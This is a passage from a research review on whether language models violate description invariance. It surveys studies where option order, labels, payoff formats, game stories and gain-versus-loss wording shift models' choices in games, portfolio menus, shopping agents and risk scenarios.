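In two of the three pairs, an agent that makes perfect use of the record will often choose differently from one that knows the odds. Lengthening the record to 100 outcomes hardly helps with the first pair, because that is still far too few to detect a difference of 0.36.

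Sampling error would also explain why the conversational frontier models came closer to the benchmark with 100 outcomes than with 20. But it can't explain why they did so much worse than the reasoning models. GPT-5.1 stayed close to the benchmark when it read histories, so the histories must have contained enough information, yet GPT-4.1 did not match the benchmark with histories from the same design. List length is not a good explanation either, because the longer lists produced better choices and, as Ge and colleagues point out, 100 payoffs take up a small fraction of the text these models can handle. The likelier problem is that the conversational models did not reliably turn a list of payoffs into an average. An experimenter could test whether averaging is the problem by giving the model the count of each payoff next to the raw list, which adds no information but does part of the arithmetic.

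### Stories and payoffs in games

In games, the story around the payoffs changes choices the most. For *GT-HARMBENCH*, Cobben, Huang and colleagues (2026) wrote 1,535 scenarios with the help of GPT-5.1, each based on one of six two-player games. In one prisoner's dilemma, a defense minister must decide whether to limit autonomous weapons while a rival state faces the same decision. The story describes the outcomes in words, including the minister's best and worst, but gives no numbers. Each of 15 models plays both roles in separate runs, and Cobben and colleagues score the two choices as a pair.

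One score counts outcomes with the highest total payoff for the two players. The other counts Nash equilibria, which are outcomes where neither player could gain by changing only their own action. The scores differ in the prisoner's dilemma because the total is highest when both players cooperate, but the only equilibrium is for both to defect. They also differ in Chicken, where each player does best by being aggressive against a cautious opponent, but each does very badly if both are aggressive.

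When Cobben and colleagues added numerical payoffs to the stories for these two games, the share of equilibrium outcomes rose by 7.7 percentage points and the share of outcomes with the highest total fell by 10.6, averaged over the 14 models that played both versions. The share with the highest total fell by 15 to 30 points for the GPT-5 family, Gemini 3 Flash, Llama 3.2 3B and Qwen3 8B, hardly changed for Claude 4.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o, Gemini 3 Pro and Llama 3.3 70B, and rose for Grok 4.1 Fast. Random variation is too small to explain the larger shifts. When the researchers ran 13 of the models five times on a subset of the stories, each model's overall score typically varied by less than two points.

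Removing the story had a much larger effect. With only a payoff matrix and the labels "Action A" and "Action B", the average rate of mutual defection in the prisoner's dilemma was 91%, compared with about 29% for the same 14 models when they read the stories. Individual models differed widely:

| Model | Mutual defection with the story | With the matrix alone |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.5 Opus | 1% | 100% |
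| GPT-5.2 | 21% | 100% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 91% | 100% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 6% | 50% |
| GPT-4o | 5% | 30% |

GPT-5.2 identified the type of game correctly about 96% of the time in a separate test, so it is unlikely that it cooperated in the stories because it failed to recognize the game. The bare matrix also didn't make models more selfish in every game. In Chicken, the two Claude models reached the highest total slightly more often without the story, and Grok 4.1 Fast did so 38 percentage points more often. In games where the players only need to pick the same option, the Claude, GPT and Gemini models all matched more often without the story. The plain labels probably helped, because "Action A" is an obvious choice for two players who can't communicate.

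These comparisons change more than presentation, because the story contains information that the matrix leaves out. An arms race endangers civilians, and a doctor who rushes a clinical trial endangers patients, but the matrix lists only the two players' payoffs. An agent that cares about other people could reasonably cooperate in the story and defect in the bare game. Adding numbers to the story is closer to a pure change of presentation. In the prisoner's dilemma, the numbers show how much better one outcome is than another, but defecting gives a player a higher payoff under any numbers that rank the outcomes the same way. Even so, a model may take the numbers as a sign that it should care only about its own score.

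Stories also affected the choices of earlier models. In *Strategic Behavior of Large Language Models* (2024), Lorè and Heydari set the same games in different situations, such as a business meeting or a conversation between friends. GPT-3.5 responded strongly to the situation but showed little grasp of the game, while GPT-4 and Llama 2 responded to both. The newer results suggest that stories still matter despite better strategic reasoning. Claude 4.5 Opus almost always defects when the dilemma is presented without a story and almost never does so in the story versions.

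### Numbers and rankings

An experimenter can also describe a game without numbers by ranking the outcomes for each player. Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?*, compared the two descriptions in August 2026 in a prisoner's dilemma with these payoffs:

| | B cooperates | B defects |
|---|---|---|
| A cooperates | A gets 2, B gets 2 | A gets 0, B gets 3 |
| A defects | A gets 3, B gets 0 | A gets 1, B gets 1 |

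The researchers gave each model a score from 0% to 100% for how similar the other player's decision-making was to its own. Many of the models treated the score as the chance that the other player would make the same choice. If that chance is s, cooperating yields 2 with probability s and 0 otherwise, for an expected payoff of 2s, while defecting yields 1 whatever the other player does. On this reasoning, an agent should cooperate if s is above 50%. Game theorists disagree about whether the reasoning is sound, because one player's choice does not cause the other's.

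A ranking does not contain enough information for this calculation. If each player receives 3 extra points whenever the other cooperates, mutual cooperation gives 5 points and defecting against a cooperator gives 6, while the other payoffs stay at 1 and 0. The ranking of the four outcomes doesn't change, but cooperating is now worth 5s, so the threshold falls to 20%. At a similarity of 30%, the agent should defect in the original game and cooperate in the new one.

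Changing the payoffs did change some models' choices. In the original game, Gemini 3 Flash, DeepSeek V4 Pro and Gemma 4 31B reached full cooperation at similarity scores between 60% and 80%. When Kundu and colleagues raised the benefits of cooperation, the same models reached nearly full cooperation at scores between 10% and 30%. Multiplying every payoff by 3 or by 10, which leaves the threshold at 50%, made no qualitative difference. GPT-5.4 mini defected in all of these conditions, so its stability is weak evidence of how it reads payoffs.

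When the models saw only rankings, their overall pattern stayed the same, but they cooperated much less at the intermediate scores where they switch from defecting to cooperating. In their written reasoning, they made up payoffs that fit the ranking, usually the standard 3, 2, 1 and 0 or a rescaled version, and calculated from those. This is sensible, but the prompt did not fully specify the payoffs, so it is not inconsistent for the models to be more cautious with a ranking than with numbers. The estimates are coarse because Kundu and colleagues took ten samples per condition, which leaves a standard error of about 16 percentage points when a model cooperates half the time.

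Rewording the scores had a clearer effect on Gemma 4. Kundu and colleagues restated them as differences, so that "80% similar" became "20% different". Gemma then cooperated only when the difference was 0%, although its payoffs had not changed. Gemini 3 Flash behaved much as before.

### One payoff matrix, several displays

Few experiments on games test the effect of format alone. None of the experiments described here shows a model the same payoff matrix as a grid, a paragraph, JSON (a text format that programs use to exchange data) and an image while keeping the story and instructions fixed. The evidence on formats for games therefore comes from experiments that also changed what the model knew.

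Psychologists found a cleaner method for people long ago. In 1967 Dean Pruitt published a study of "decomposed" prisoner's dilemmas, which show players what each of their actions gives to themselves and to the other player, instead of showing a matrix. Kundu and colleagues' matrix can take any of these forms:

| Display | If you cooperate | If you defect |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | You get 0, the other gets 2 | You get 1, the other gets 0 |
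| 2 | You get 1, the other gets 1 | You get 2, the other loses 1 |
| 3 | You lose 1, the other gets 3 | You get 0, the other gets 1 |

A player's total is the amount from their own action plus the amount from the other player's action. In display 2, for example, if both cooperate, each gets 1 from their own action and 1 from the other's, for a total of 2. If only one defects, the defector gets 2 + 1 = 3 and the cooperator gets 1 − 1 = 0. All three displays produce the same matrix, in which defecting gives the player 1 more and the other player 2 less. But display 1 makes cooperating look like giving a gift, while display 2 makes defecting look like doing harm.

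Pruitt found that people cooperated at different rates depending on the display, even though the game was the same. The method works for any matrix in which the payoffs for mutual cooperation and mutual defection add up to the same total as the payoffs for cooperating alone and defecting alone. Here both sums are 3. Ong's dollar version doesn't meet this condition, because the losses add up to $4 in one case and $5 in the other. With a suitable matrix, an experimenter could give a language model all three displays with no story and every payoff included. If cooperation varied more between displays than between repeats of the same display, the model would have violated description invariance.

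## How much do the order and labels of options matter?

Reversing a list of options tests description invariance more cleanly than changing the format or story. Order rarely affects a model's choice when one option is much better than the rest, but it often determines the choice when two options are close in value.

### Identical, close and clearly different portfolios

Buchanan and Foster's reflexivity index measures label bias in the extreme case, where both labels stand for the same portfolio. An unbiased model scores 1. Nine of the twelve models scored below 0.09, including all five closed models. GPT-4o scored about 0.01, meaning it gave one of the two letters about 99.5% of the time. Claude 4.6 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite scored 0.000.

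Investors rarely face two identical portfolios, so the more useful measure is the position-determined rate, which is how often a model picks the same position after the two portfolios are swapped. Buchanan and Foster measured it for the seven open-weight models on three kinds of menu, with 180 pairs of each kind per model. In "clear" menus, one portfolio has both a higher return and a lower risk. In "trade-off" menus, the portfolio with the higher return also has the higher risk. In "equal" menus, the two portfolios have the same value under the utility formula fitted to the model.

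| Model | Reflexivity | Clear | Trade-off | Equal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 31B | 0.000 | 0% | 4% | 36% |
| Qwen3 14B | 0.001 | 0% | 16% | 39% |
| Qwen3 8B | 0.014 | 0% | 20% | 53% |
| Ministral 3 8B | 0.088 | 0% | 9% | 43% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.269 | 0% | 15% | 59% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.797 | 0% | 18% | 27% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.836 | 0% | 14% | 38% |
| All seven | | 0% | 14% | 42% |

The rates rise from left to right because the models' preferences get weaker. After the mirror correction, these preferences averaged 6.1 logits in the clear menus, 4.2 in the trade-offs and 1.8 in the equal menus. The bonus for a slot averaged 1.4 logits or less in every model, which is too small to overturn a preference of 6 logits but often large enough to overturn a weak one. A benchmark of questions with obvious answers would therefore show no position bias in any of these models.

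The rate of 42% would probably be higher if the models were indifferent between the options on the equal menus. Those options are equal under the utility formula, but the formula only approximates what the models prefer. A preference of 1.8 logits makes a model pick its favored portfolio about 86% of the time at a temperature of 1.

The reflexivity index poorly predicts how a model handles real trade-offs. Gemma 4 has the lowest score in the table, but position decides the smallest share of its trade-offs because the model responds strongly to differences in return and risk. Llama 3.1 8B chooses almost evenly between identical portfolios, favoring the first slot by only about 0.2 logits. But its preferences are so weak that this bonus still decides 14% of its trade-offs.

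The bias costs an investor nothing when the portfolios are identical. Buchanan and Foster also write that the models show it only in that case, but their own figure of 14% on real trade-offs contradicts this. Even if position decides only when two portfolios are nearly equal by the model's standard, they may be far from equal by the investor's. For a model with a risk aversion of 0.005, a portfolio with a 6% return and a 10% standard deviation has almost the same utility as one with a 10% return and a 29% standard deviation. A retiree who needs the money next year would care a great deal which one the model picked. These errors also don't cancel out over many customers, because they all favor the product in the same position.

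### One game in four versions

An experiment with games from 2024 used all four layouts needed to separate position from label. Herr, Acero and colleagues (2024), in *Are Large Language Models Strategic Decision Makers?*, used a prisoner's dilemma with the same payoffs as the one from Kundu and colleagues in the previous section. They wrote the game in four versions:

| | The prompt names A first | The prompt names B first |
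|---|---|---|
| A means cooperate | Cooperation comes first, as A | Cooperation comes second, as A |
| B means cooperate | Cooperation comes second, as B | Cooperation comes first, as B |

The prompt described the payoffs in sentences and never used the words "cooperate" or "defect". Herr and colleagues also varied whether each player was told to pursue their own gain or the common gain. This made 16 setups, and they ran each one 100 times. These are the results when the models answered without reasoning first. The last two columns are averages over the two orders.

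| Model | Picks A when A comes first | Picks A when B comes first | Picks the first slot | Picks the letter A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 66% | 0% | 83% | 33% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 25% | 15% | 55% | 20% |
| GPT-4o | 31% | 75% | 28% | 53% |
| Llama 3 8B | 100% | 50% | 75% | 75% |

Each letter appears equally often in each slot and stands equally often for each action, so a model that chose only by the payoffs would score 50% in both of the last columns. GPT-4o strongly favored the second slot but had hardly any preference between the letters. GPT-4 Turbo had hardly any preference between the slots but picked the letter B 80% of the time. Herr and colleagues correctly describe its positional bias as much weaker than GPT-3.5's, but an experiment that varied only the order would have missed its bias toward B.

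A preference for one label can look like a social attitude. Herr and colleagues compared GPT-4o with people in a stag hunt, a game in which cooperating pays best, but only if the other player also cooperates. Both GPT-4o and the people chose B, the cooperative action, more often than A. When the researchers swapped the labels, so that B was the selfish action, GPT-4o still chose B more often. Its apparent agreement with people therefore depended on which action was labeled B.

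All four models date from 2024 or earlier, and they favor different slots and letters, so their results are weak evidence about current models. The method of testing all four versions still applies to newer work, since the matches that Lorè and colleagues ran in 2026 used only one version.

### When the first option is a sensible choice

Choosing the first option can be a good strategy in coordination games, where two players who can't communicate both do best by choosing the same option. Cobben and colleagues included 180 such scenarios. Players who choose at random match half the time. With numerical payoffs in the prompt, the models matched 85% of the time when the options stayed in their default order. Shuffling the options lowered this rate by 10.5 percentage points on average, but only by 3 to 6 points for GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and Claude 4.5 Sonnet.

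The economist Thomas Schelling called an option that stands out to both players a focal point. The first item on a list can serve as one only if both players see the list in the same order. If the experiment randomizes each player's order independently, two players who always take the first option will match half the time instead of every time. On that assumption, a loss of 10.5 points means the models had relied on order in about a fifth of the scenarios. For the three models that lost the least, the share would be between 6% and 12%.

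The loss is therefore weak evidence of a mistake. Two copies of a model that see the same list can coordinate by both picking the first item, and they would do worse if they ignored the order. Relying on order would be a mistake if they kept doing it after learning that the other player's list may be different. The experiment would test for that mistake if the prompt told each player that the options appear in random order.

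### Products on a page

A shopper has nobody to coordinate with, so position should matter only if it gives information about the product. In *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?*, Allouah, Besbes and colleagues (2025) built a mock online store that shows eight products in two rows of four. An agent receives a screenshot of the page and instructions to choose a good product for a typical person, explain its reasoning and put the product in the cart. The researchers ran about 500 pages in each of eight product categories, from toothpaste to washing machines, and randomly varied the products' positions, prices, ratings, review counts and badges on each page.

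They used the choices to estimate how much each row and column adds to a product's appeal. These estimates imply the following purchase shares for eight identical products. Without a position effect, each share would be 12.5%.

| Model | Row | Column 1 | Column 2 | Column 3 | Column 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | Top | 11% | 27% | 23% | 15% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | Bottom | 3% | 8% | 7% | 5% |
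| GPT-4.1 | Top | 37% | 12% | 12% | 12% |
| GPT-4.1 | Bottom | 13% | 4% | 4% | 4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Top | 13% | 8% | 20% | 17% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Bottom | 9% | 6% | 14% | 12% |

All three models favor the top row, but the best spot on the page differs for each. A seller who moves from the bottom right corner to the top left gains far more with GPT-4.1 than with Gemini 2.5 Flash. These preferences may not last, since an update to Gemini 2.5 Flash reversed which row it favored.

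The preference for the top row may be reasonable, because real stores often put relevant or popular products first and the agents had no way of knowing that this store had shuffled them. The column preferences are hard to explain this way. If column position indicated quality, the three models should favor roughly the same columns, but they don't.

The effect also appears without a screenshot. When the researchers replaced the page with a ranked JSON list without images, Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4.1 favored the first position and Gemini 2.5 Flash favored the third. Telling the agents to ignore position made little difference in either format. Also telling them to prioritize price made them much more sensitive to price but left some position bias.

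Allouah and colleagues also tested whether models pick a listing that is only slightly better than the rest. When all the listings on a page were identical except that one was slightly cheaper, GPT-4.1 failed to pick the cheaper one about 9% of the time. When the only difference was a rating 0.1 stars higher, it failed about 15% of the time. The models made fewer mistakes as the gaps grew. Some of these failures may come from overlooking a small difference and not from position. But they show that the 0% in Buchanan and Foster's clear menus depends on the size of the advantage, because here too one option was better and the others had nothing to offset it.

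### What is the first place worth?

A price equivalent expresses the value of a position in money. It is the price difference that would shift an agent's choice as much as the position does. Allouah and colleagues' model gives it directly, because it measures the appeal of the top row and the effect of price on the same scale:

Price equivalent = exp(effect of the top row / price sensitivity) − 1

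For GPT-4.1, the effect of the top row is 1.045 and the price sensitivity is 1.612, so moving a product from the bottom row to the top would offset a price increase of exp(1.045/1.612) − 1, or about 91%. The equivalent increase is about 113% for Claude Sonnet 4 and 17% for Gemini 2.5 Flash.

In *A Cue's Hidden Price*, Buecheler, Berbeglia and Guo (2026) found much lower values. They showed models two products with matching ratings and specifications, and raised the price of one in steps, up to 26%. Each product appeared first in half of the trials. In the main part of the study, one product carried an added sentence, such as a claim about its popularity. Without that sentence, being first was worth at most 3.2% of the price for models that respond strongly to price. It was worth 14% for GPT-4o mini, and more than 80% for Amazon's Nova Micro and Llama 3.1 8B, which hardly respond to price.

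The two studies used different models, but their results probably differ more because of the products they compared. When two products are otherwise the same, there is no reason to pay more for one, and GPT-4o picked the one that cost 10% more in only 1% of trials. When products also differ in brand, rating and reviews, price is only one of several considerations. Allouah and colleagues' estimates for GPT-4.1 imply that raising a product's price by 10% lowers its odds of selection by only about 14%. The first position therefore offsets a larger price difference in a realistic store than in a comparison of matched products, and no single price equivalent can describe a model's position bias.

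Averages can also understate the bias. GPT-4o picked the first product in 56.3% of 14,976 trials, but many of these were easy choices because one product was much more expensive or had an added sentence making a persuasive claim. The rate rose to about 65% when the added sentence had little influence. When the two products had the same price and no added sentence, every model picked the first one nearly every time. This agrees with the low reflexivity scores, but the models had to answer "Left" or "Right", so a preference for the word "Left" may account for part of the bias.

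Position also changed the effect of the added sentence. When a product with "Only a few left in stock" in its description came first, it could cost 6.1% more before GPT-4o picked it less than half the time, but only 0.9% more when it came second. Buecheler and colleagues warn that the balanced design doesn't remove this dependence. It gives the result for an agent that sees each order half the time, but a real store may always use the same order.

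### List order and arrival order

When an agent negotiates with sellers, its choice could depend on the order in which a search lists them or the order in which their offers later arrive. *Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025), a Microsoft study, simulates a market in which some agents shop for customers and others represent restaurants or building contractors. A customer's agent searches for businesses, sends them questions, receives proposals with prices and pays for one of them.

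To test list order, the researchers created three identical businesses and changed only their positions in the search results. GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash bought from all three at nearly equal rates. The small open-weight model Qwen3-4B bought from the third-listed restaurant 57% of the time and the third-listed contractor 67% of the time.

The order in which proposals arrived mattered far more. Across all the models, the first won between 60% and 100% of the time, and the third almost never won. GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5 took the first proposal every time in some conditions. The effect was weakest for GPT-4.1 with contractors, where the first proposal won 60% of the time and the third 13%.

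The strong effect of arrival order makes the weak effect of list order harder to interpret. If an agent writes to all three businesses and accepts the first reply, its purchases will be spread evenly over the list as long as the replies arrive in random order. The same agent could still strongly prefer one position in a fixed list. This may partly explain why list order mattered so little here and so much in Allouah and colleagues' store, where the agent saw all the products at once and didn't have to wait for replies.

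Accepting the first proposal also differs from favoring the top of a list. An agent that pays before the second offer arrives has seen only one offer, so it hasn't violated description invariance. It has followed a rule for when to stop searching, much like the agent in the first section that takes the first gamble worth more than $2.50. The rule does no harm if the offers are identical and helps if waiting is harmful, but it works badly when a better offer is coming.

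Bansal and colleagues found signs of such a loss in another experiment. When they raised the number of search results from 3 to 100, the total benefit to customers fell by 65% with Claude Sonnet 4, by 44% with GPT-5 on minimal reasoning and by 4% with GPT-4o. They suggest that agents with more options contact more unsuitable businesses and then accept an early, poor offer. They did not test this explanation separately, and longer lists may also have confused the agents in other ways. To separate impatience from position bias, an experiment could hold all the proposals until the last one was ready and then deliver them together in random order.

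### Letters and names

Letters such as A and B carry no information about the options, so any preference for one letter over another is arbitrary. But a player can infer what an action means from a name like "cooperate" or "accelerate". The fairest comparison would change the names of the actions while keeping the payoffs, order and instructions fixed.

Cobben and colleagues' 2026 experiment comes close to isolating the effect of labels. Models defected far more often when a bare matrix with the labels "Action A" and "Action B" replaced the stories. But the stories and the meaningful names were removed together, so we can't tell how much of the change came from the names. An experimenter could find out by giving the bare matrix three sets of labels: A and B, "cooperate" and "defect", and the same two words exchanged. A model that works only from the payoffs would choose the same row every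 time, so switching rows when the words were exchanged would show that the labels affected its choice.

A game's name can matter too. When Herr and colleagues added the names "Prisoner's Dilemma" and "Stag Hunt" to the prompt, GPT-4o became less biased by other irrelevant details, even though the names did not change the payoffs. They suggest that the names let the model draw on what it had learned about these games instead of working out the answer from the payoffs.

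The best-known test with people is *The Name of the Game* (Liberman, Samuels and Ross, 2004), in which American students played a repeated prisoner's dilemma called either the "Community Game" or the "Wall Street Game". In the first round, about two-thirds cooperated in the Community Game and about one-third in the Wall Street Game. Acquaintances had nominated the students as especially likely to cooperate or to defect, but these nominations did not predict the students' choices. The name also had a large effect in a second experiment, with Israeli pilots.

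A player who hears "Community Game" may reasonably expect the other player, who has heard the same name, to cooperate. In a repeated game, that expectation can make cooperating the better choice. It can also matter in a single round to someone who is willing to cooperate but doesn't want to be exploited. The name then works as a signal that both players can use, like the first item on a shared list. The effect of the name may therefore not be a plain violation of description invariance, even though the payoffs were the same under both names.

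Ellingsen, Johannesson and colleagues (2012), in *Social Framing Effects*, found support for this explanation. People cooperated more in a "Community Game" than in a "Stock Market Game" when both players chose at the same time. The difference disappeared when the players moved one after the other or when only one of them had a choice. If the word "community" made people want to cooperate, it should have increased cooperation in those versions too.

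The same check would work for language models. An experimenter could vary the game's name while telling the model that the other player has already cooperated, or already defected, and that there will be no further rounds. If the name still changed the model's choice, expectations about the other player's move could not be the reason.

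## Does describing the same outcome as a gain or a loss change the choice?

Unlike reversing a list, restating a gain as a loss changes the description of each option. Most language models in recent tests chose differently after such a change, some far more often than people do. The size of the effect depends heavily on the model and the exact wording, and in the most famous test problem it isn't clear that the two versions mean the same thing.

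### The Asian disease problem

Tversky and Kahneman (1981), in *The Framing of Decisions and the Psychology of Choice*, asked students to imagine an outbreak of "an unusual Asian disease" that would probably kill 600 people. The students had to choose between two programs to fight it. One group read about lives saved and another about deaths:

| Version | Sure program | Risky program | Chose the sure program |
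|---|---|---|---|
| Gain (152 students) | 200 people will be saved | 1/3 chance that 600 are saved, 2/3 chance that nobody is | 72% |
| Loss (155 students) | 400 people will die | 1/3 chance that nobody dies, 2/3 chance that 600 die | 22% |

If 200 of the 600 people are saved, the other 400 die. The two sure programs therefore seem the same, and so do the two gambles. All four leave 200 people alive on average, but the popular choice changed with the wording.

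Tversky and Kahneman explain the result with prospect theory, which holds that people judge an outcome by its distance from a reference point and not by the final state it leads to. The word "saved" suggests a reference point at which all 600 people die, so every survivor is a gain. The word "die" suggests one at which everybody lives, so every death is a loss. Each additional gain or loss then matters less than the one before. Kühberger (2023), in *A systematic review of risky-choice framing effects*, gives a standard formula for the value of an outcome x:

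v(x) = x^0.88 for gains, and v(x) = −2.25 × (−x)^0.88 for losses

Saving 200 people has a value of about 106. Saving 600 has a value of about 278, so a one-third chance of saving them is worth only 93, which makes the sure program more attractive. In the loss version, 400 certain deaths have a value of about −439 and a two-thirds chance of 600 deaths has a value of about −418, so the gamble is more attractive. According to the theory, people also give moderate and high probabilities too little weight, which strengthens both preferences.

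The reversal comes from the curve, which bends one way for gains and the other for losses. The factor of 2.25 represents loss aversion, the tendency to feel a loss more strongly than an equal gain. It multiplies both loss options, so it can't change which one is better. Loss aversion matters more for gambles that mix gains and losses, such as a coin toss to win or lose $100.

These attitudes can cost money. Tversky and Kahneman gave 150 people two decisions at once. Most chose a sure gain of $240 over a 25% chance of winning $1,000, and most chose a 75% chance of losing $1,000 over a sure loss of $750. Together, these choices give a 25% chance of winning $240 and a 75% chance of losing $760. The two rejected options together give a 25% chance of winning $250 and a 75% chance of losing $750, which is $10 better either way. The worse combination was chosen by 73% of people. When another group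 saw the combined gambles, everyone chose the better one.

The original disease problem produced a larger effect than similar problems usually do. Kühberger reports a meta-analysis of more than 40 studies of such problems, in which 63% of people chose the sure gain and 41% chose the sure loss, a gap of 22 percentage points compared with 50 in the original. A later study that varied the topic, the amounts and the odds found an average gap of about 26 points.

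### Six models and four emergencies

In November 2026, Chandramouli and Gernand gave six models the same kind of choice in *Information Access and Gain-Loss Framing in Six Large Language Models*. Each of their four scenarios puts 600 units at risk: people in an outbreak, thousands of dollars in a reserve fund, pieces of city equipment in a storm, or hectares of forest in a wildfire. The safe option saves a third of the units, and the risky option saves all or none. In two scenarios, the chance of saving all of them is 1 in 3, and in the other two it is somewhere between 10% and 50%. Every scenario has a gain version and a loss version, so a difference between topics can't be mistaken for a framing effect.

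In some runs, the models could read some of seven "information cards" about the options before choosing, with a limit of two, three or four cards. The cards covered subjects such as timing, side effects and the worst case. The gap in the table is the share of safe choices under gain wording minus the share under loss wording, in percentage points.

| Model | Safe choices, gain (no cards) | Safe choices, loss (no cards) | Gap, no cards | Gap, 2 cards | Gap, 4 cards |
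|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 Maverick | 84% | 5% | 79 | 44 | 32 |
| Qwen3 235B | 98% | 28% | 69 | 2 | 10 |
| GPT-4.1 | 100% | 38% | 62 | 11 | 4 |
| GPT-4o mini | 83% | 23% | 60 | 36 | 66 |
| GPT-4o | 100% | 59% | 41 | 15 | 6 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 97% | 70% | 27 | 17 | 7 |

Without cards, all six models took more risks under loss wording. GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash still chose the safe option most of the time, though prospect theory predicts a preference for the gamble. Chandramouli and Gernand did not test reasoning models, which tend to show smaller framing effects.

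Most of these gaps are much larger than the 22 points found in people, but the two numbers measure different things. People differ in their attitudes to risk, and some would choose the safe option under any wording. Repeated runs of one model on one prompt all start from the same logits, so a change in those logits affects every run. If loss wording moves the safe option's logit from 1 above the risky option's to 1 below it, the share of safe choices drops from 73% to 27%.

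The scenarios also pair options that are close in value. When the odds are 1 in 3, both options keep 200 units on average. A small influence, such as wording or the order of options, can decide between options this close. The gaps therefore don't measure how often loss wording would lead a model to reject a clearly better option.

### Did information reduce the effect?

The gap was smaller with two cards than with none in every model, but Chandramouli and Gernand give two reasons why the information may not be the only cause. First, the prompt format also changed. A model without cards answered right away, while a model with cards first named the ones it wanted and then answered in a second turn. Second, when the number of cards rose from two to four and the format stayed the same, the gap shrank in four models but grew by 8 points in Qwen3 and by 30 points in GPT-4o mini.

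The cards also make the safe option more attractive. In the outbreak, for example, the risky program takes about two weeks to work and may have unknown side effects. Such details can shrink the gap without making a model less sensitive to wording. Suppose a model chooses the safe option 99% of the time under gain wording and 38% under loss wording, and the cards add 3 logits to the safe option in both cases. The shares rise to almost 100% and about 92%, so the gap falls from 61 points to about 7, even though the wording shifts the logits as much as before.

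Something similar may have happened with Gemini 2.5 Flash. Its gap fell from 27 points with no cards to 7 with four, but in Chandramouli and Gernand's regression, loss wording lowered the log-odds of a safe choice by an estimated 2.1 in both cases.

A group of 198 students at Penn State also responded to the scenarios. When they had opened at most one card, they chose the safe option 69% of the time in the gain scenarios and 49% in the loss scenarios. This is only a loose comparison with the models, because every student saw the outbreak and fund scenarios framed as gains, then the storm and wildfire scenarios framed as losses. The difference could come from the topics or from fatigue, since the students opened fewer cards in the later scenarios. The students also decided how many cards to open and read each one before choosing the next, whereas the models had to name all their cards in advance.

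### Has the model seen the problem before?

A language model's training data may include the disease problem and decades of commentary on it. The model could then repeat the usual human answers, which would exaggerate a framing effect, or answer both versions the same way because the commentary described them as equivalent, which would hide one. In *Online panels in social science research*, about 25% of workers on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online tasks, reported having seen the problem before, and the framing effect was about the same size for them. This is only weak evidence that prior exposure has little effect on models, because a worker who remembers a survey question has probably not read the research on it.

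One of Chandramouli and Gernand's results may reflect memorization. When GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o had cards, they chose the safe option at least 96% of the time in every version except the outbreak in which "400 people will die for certain," where the shares were 73% and 66%. The models may have recognized the textbook problem or responded to the mention of deaths, which no other scenario contains. Chandramouli and Gernand did not test either explanation.

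Memorizing the sentence about 400 deaths can't explain the whole effect. Without cards, all six models still showed gaps of at least 23 points when the loss scenarios were the storm and the wildfire. With cards, GPT-4o mini chose the safe option least often when it meant losing $400,000 from the reserve fund (21% of runs, compared with 44% for the 400 deaths). However, all four scenarios keep the classic total of 600 and sure loss of 400, so a model might recognize the pattern even when the topic is new.

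A test with new numbers would be stronger. DeKay (2026), in *Risky-choice framing effects persist when option descriptions are matched and complete*, used such numbers with human participants. In his scenarios, 3,000 people, 24,000 acres of crops, $15,000 or 7,200 animals are at risk, and the gamble's chance of success ranges from one-fourth to one-half.

### Advice about a single action

For *Same Probabilities, Different Advice*, published in October 2026, Zhang and colleagues moved further from the textbook problem by writing 240 scenarios about health care, finance, education and careers, and legal disputes. In one, a user is thinking of investing $8,000 of their $20,000 savings in a friend's startup. The gain version gives a 60% chance that the investment will lead to a positive financial outcome, and the loss version gives a 40% chance that it will not. Each scenario also appears with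 a 20%, 40% and 80% chance of success. Seven models answered "yes," "no" or "uncertain."

The models gave different recommendations for the gain and loss versions in 32.4% of the 6,644 groups where they gave valid answers to the gain, loss and neutral versions. The rate was 63% for GPT-4o mini and between 22% and 33% for the other six models: GPT-5, GPT-4.1 mini, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Gemini 3 Flash, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Qwen3-VL-235B.

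Models switched between "yes" and "no" in only 0.63% of groups, and 98% of these changes involved "uncertain." When the wording changed from gain to loss, the answer went from "uncertain" to "no" in 1,301 groups and from "yes" to "uncertain" in 681. At least 92% of the changes therefore made the advice less favorable to the action when the prompt mentioned failure.

Loss wording made models more willing to take risks in Chandramouli and Gernand's scenarios but more cautious in Zhang and colleagues'. The likely reason is that it described the safe option in the first case and the risky one in the second. In the disease problem, "400 people will die" makes the safe option sound bad, so the gamble becomes more attractive. The startup scenario has no sure loss to avoid, and "a 40% chance that it will not" makes the risky action sound bad. Psychologists call this second kind attribute framing.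 In a standard example, people rate ground beef more highly when it is described as 80% lean than as 20% fat. Kühberger notes that prospect theory can't explain the beef result, since the shopper faces no gamble, and that most researchers attribute it to the associations of positive and negative words. If a developer tried to correct for framing by making a model more cautious whenever it read about losses, its advice on the startup would get worse, because loss wording already makes models more cautious there.

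The wording mattered most when the odds were poor. The models also rated each action's risk from 1 to 5. Loss wording raised the average rating by 0.54 points when the chance of success was 20%, but by only 0.11 points when it was 80%. A user who reports an 80% chance of failure tends to get a stronger warning than one who reports a 20% chance of success.

Zhang and colleagues checked whether their fixed sentence templates had caused the effect. They rewrote 32 of the scenarios in a conversational style and ran both styles three times on GPT-4o mini, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.6. The recommendation changed between frames in 36.8% of comparisons with the templates and 34.2% with the conversational prompts, so the style made little difference. When an identical prompt was repeated, the recommendation changed in only 7% of comparisons. Stating both probabilities in the same sentence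 reduced the rate between frames to about that level.

Zhang and colleagues don't report how often the advice changed when they reworded a scenario but kept the frame, so this check doesn't provide a paraphrase baseline. That rate could be substantial, as it was in Hwang and colleagues' experiment. The direction of the changes is better evidence of a true framing effect, since neutral rewording should make advice more favorable about as often as less favorable.

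### Does "200 saved" mean exactly 200?

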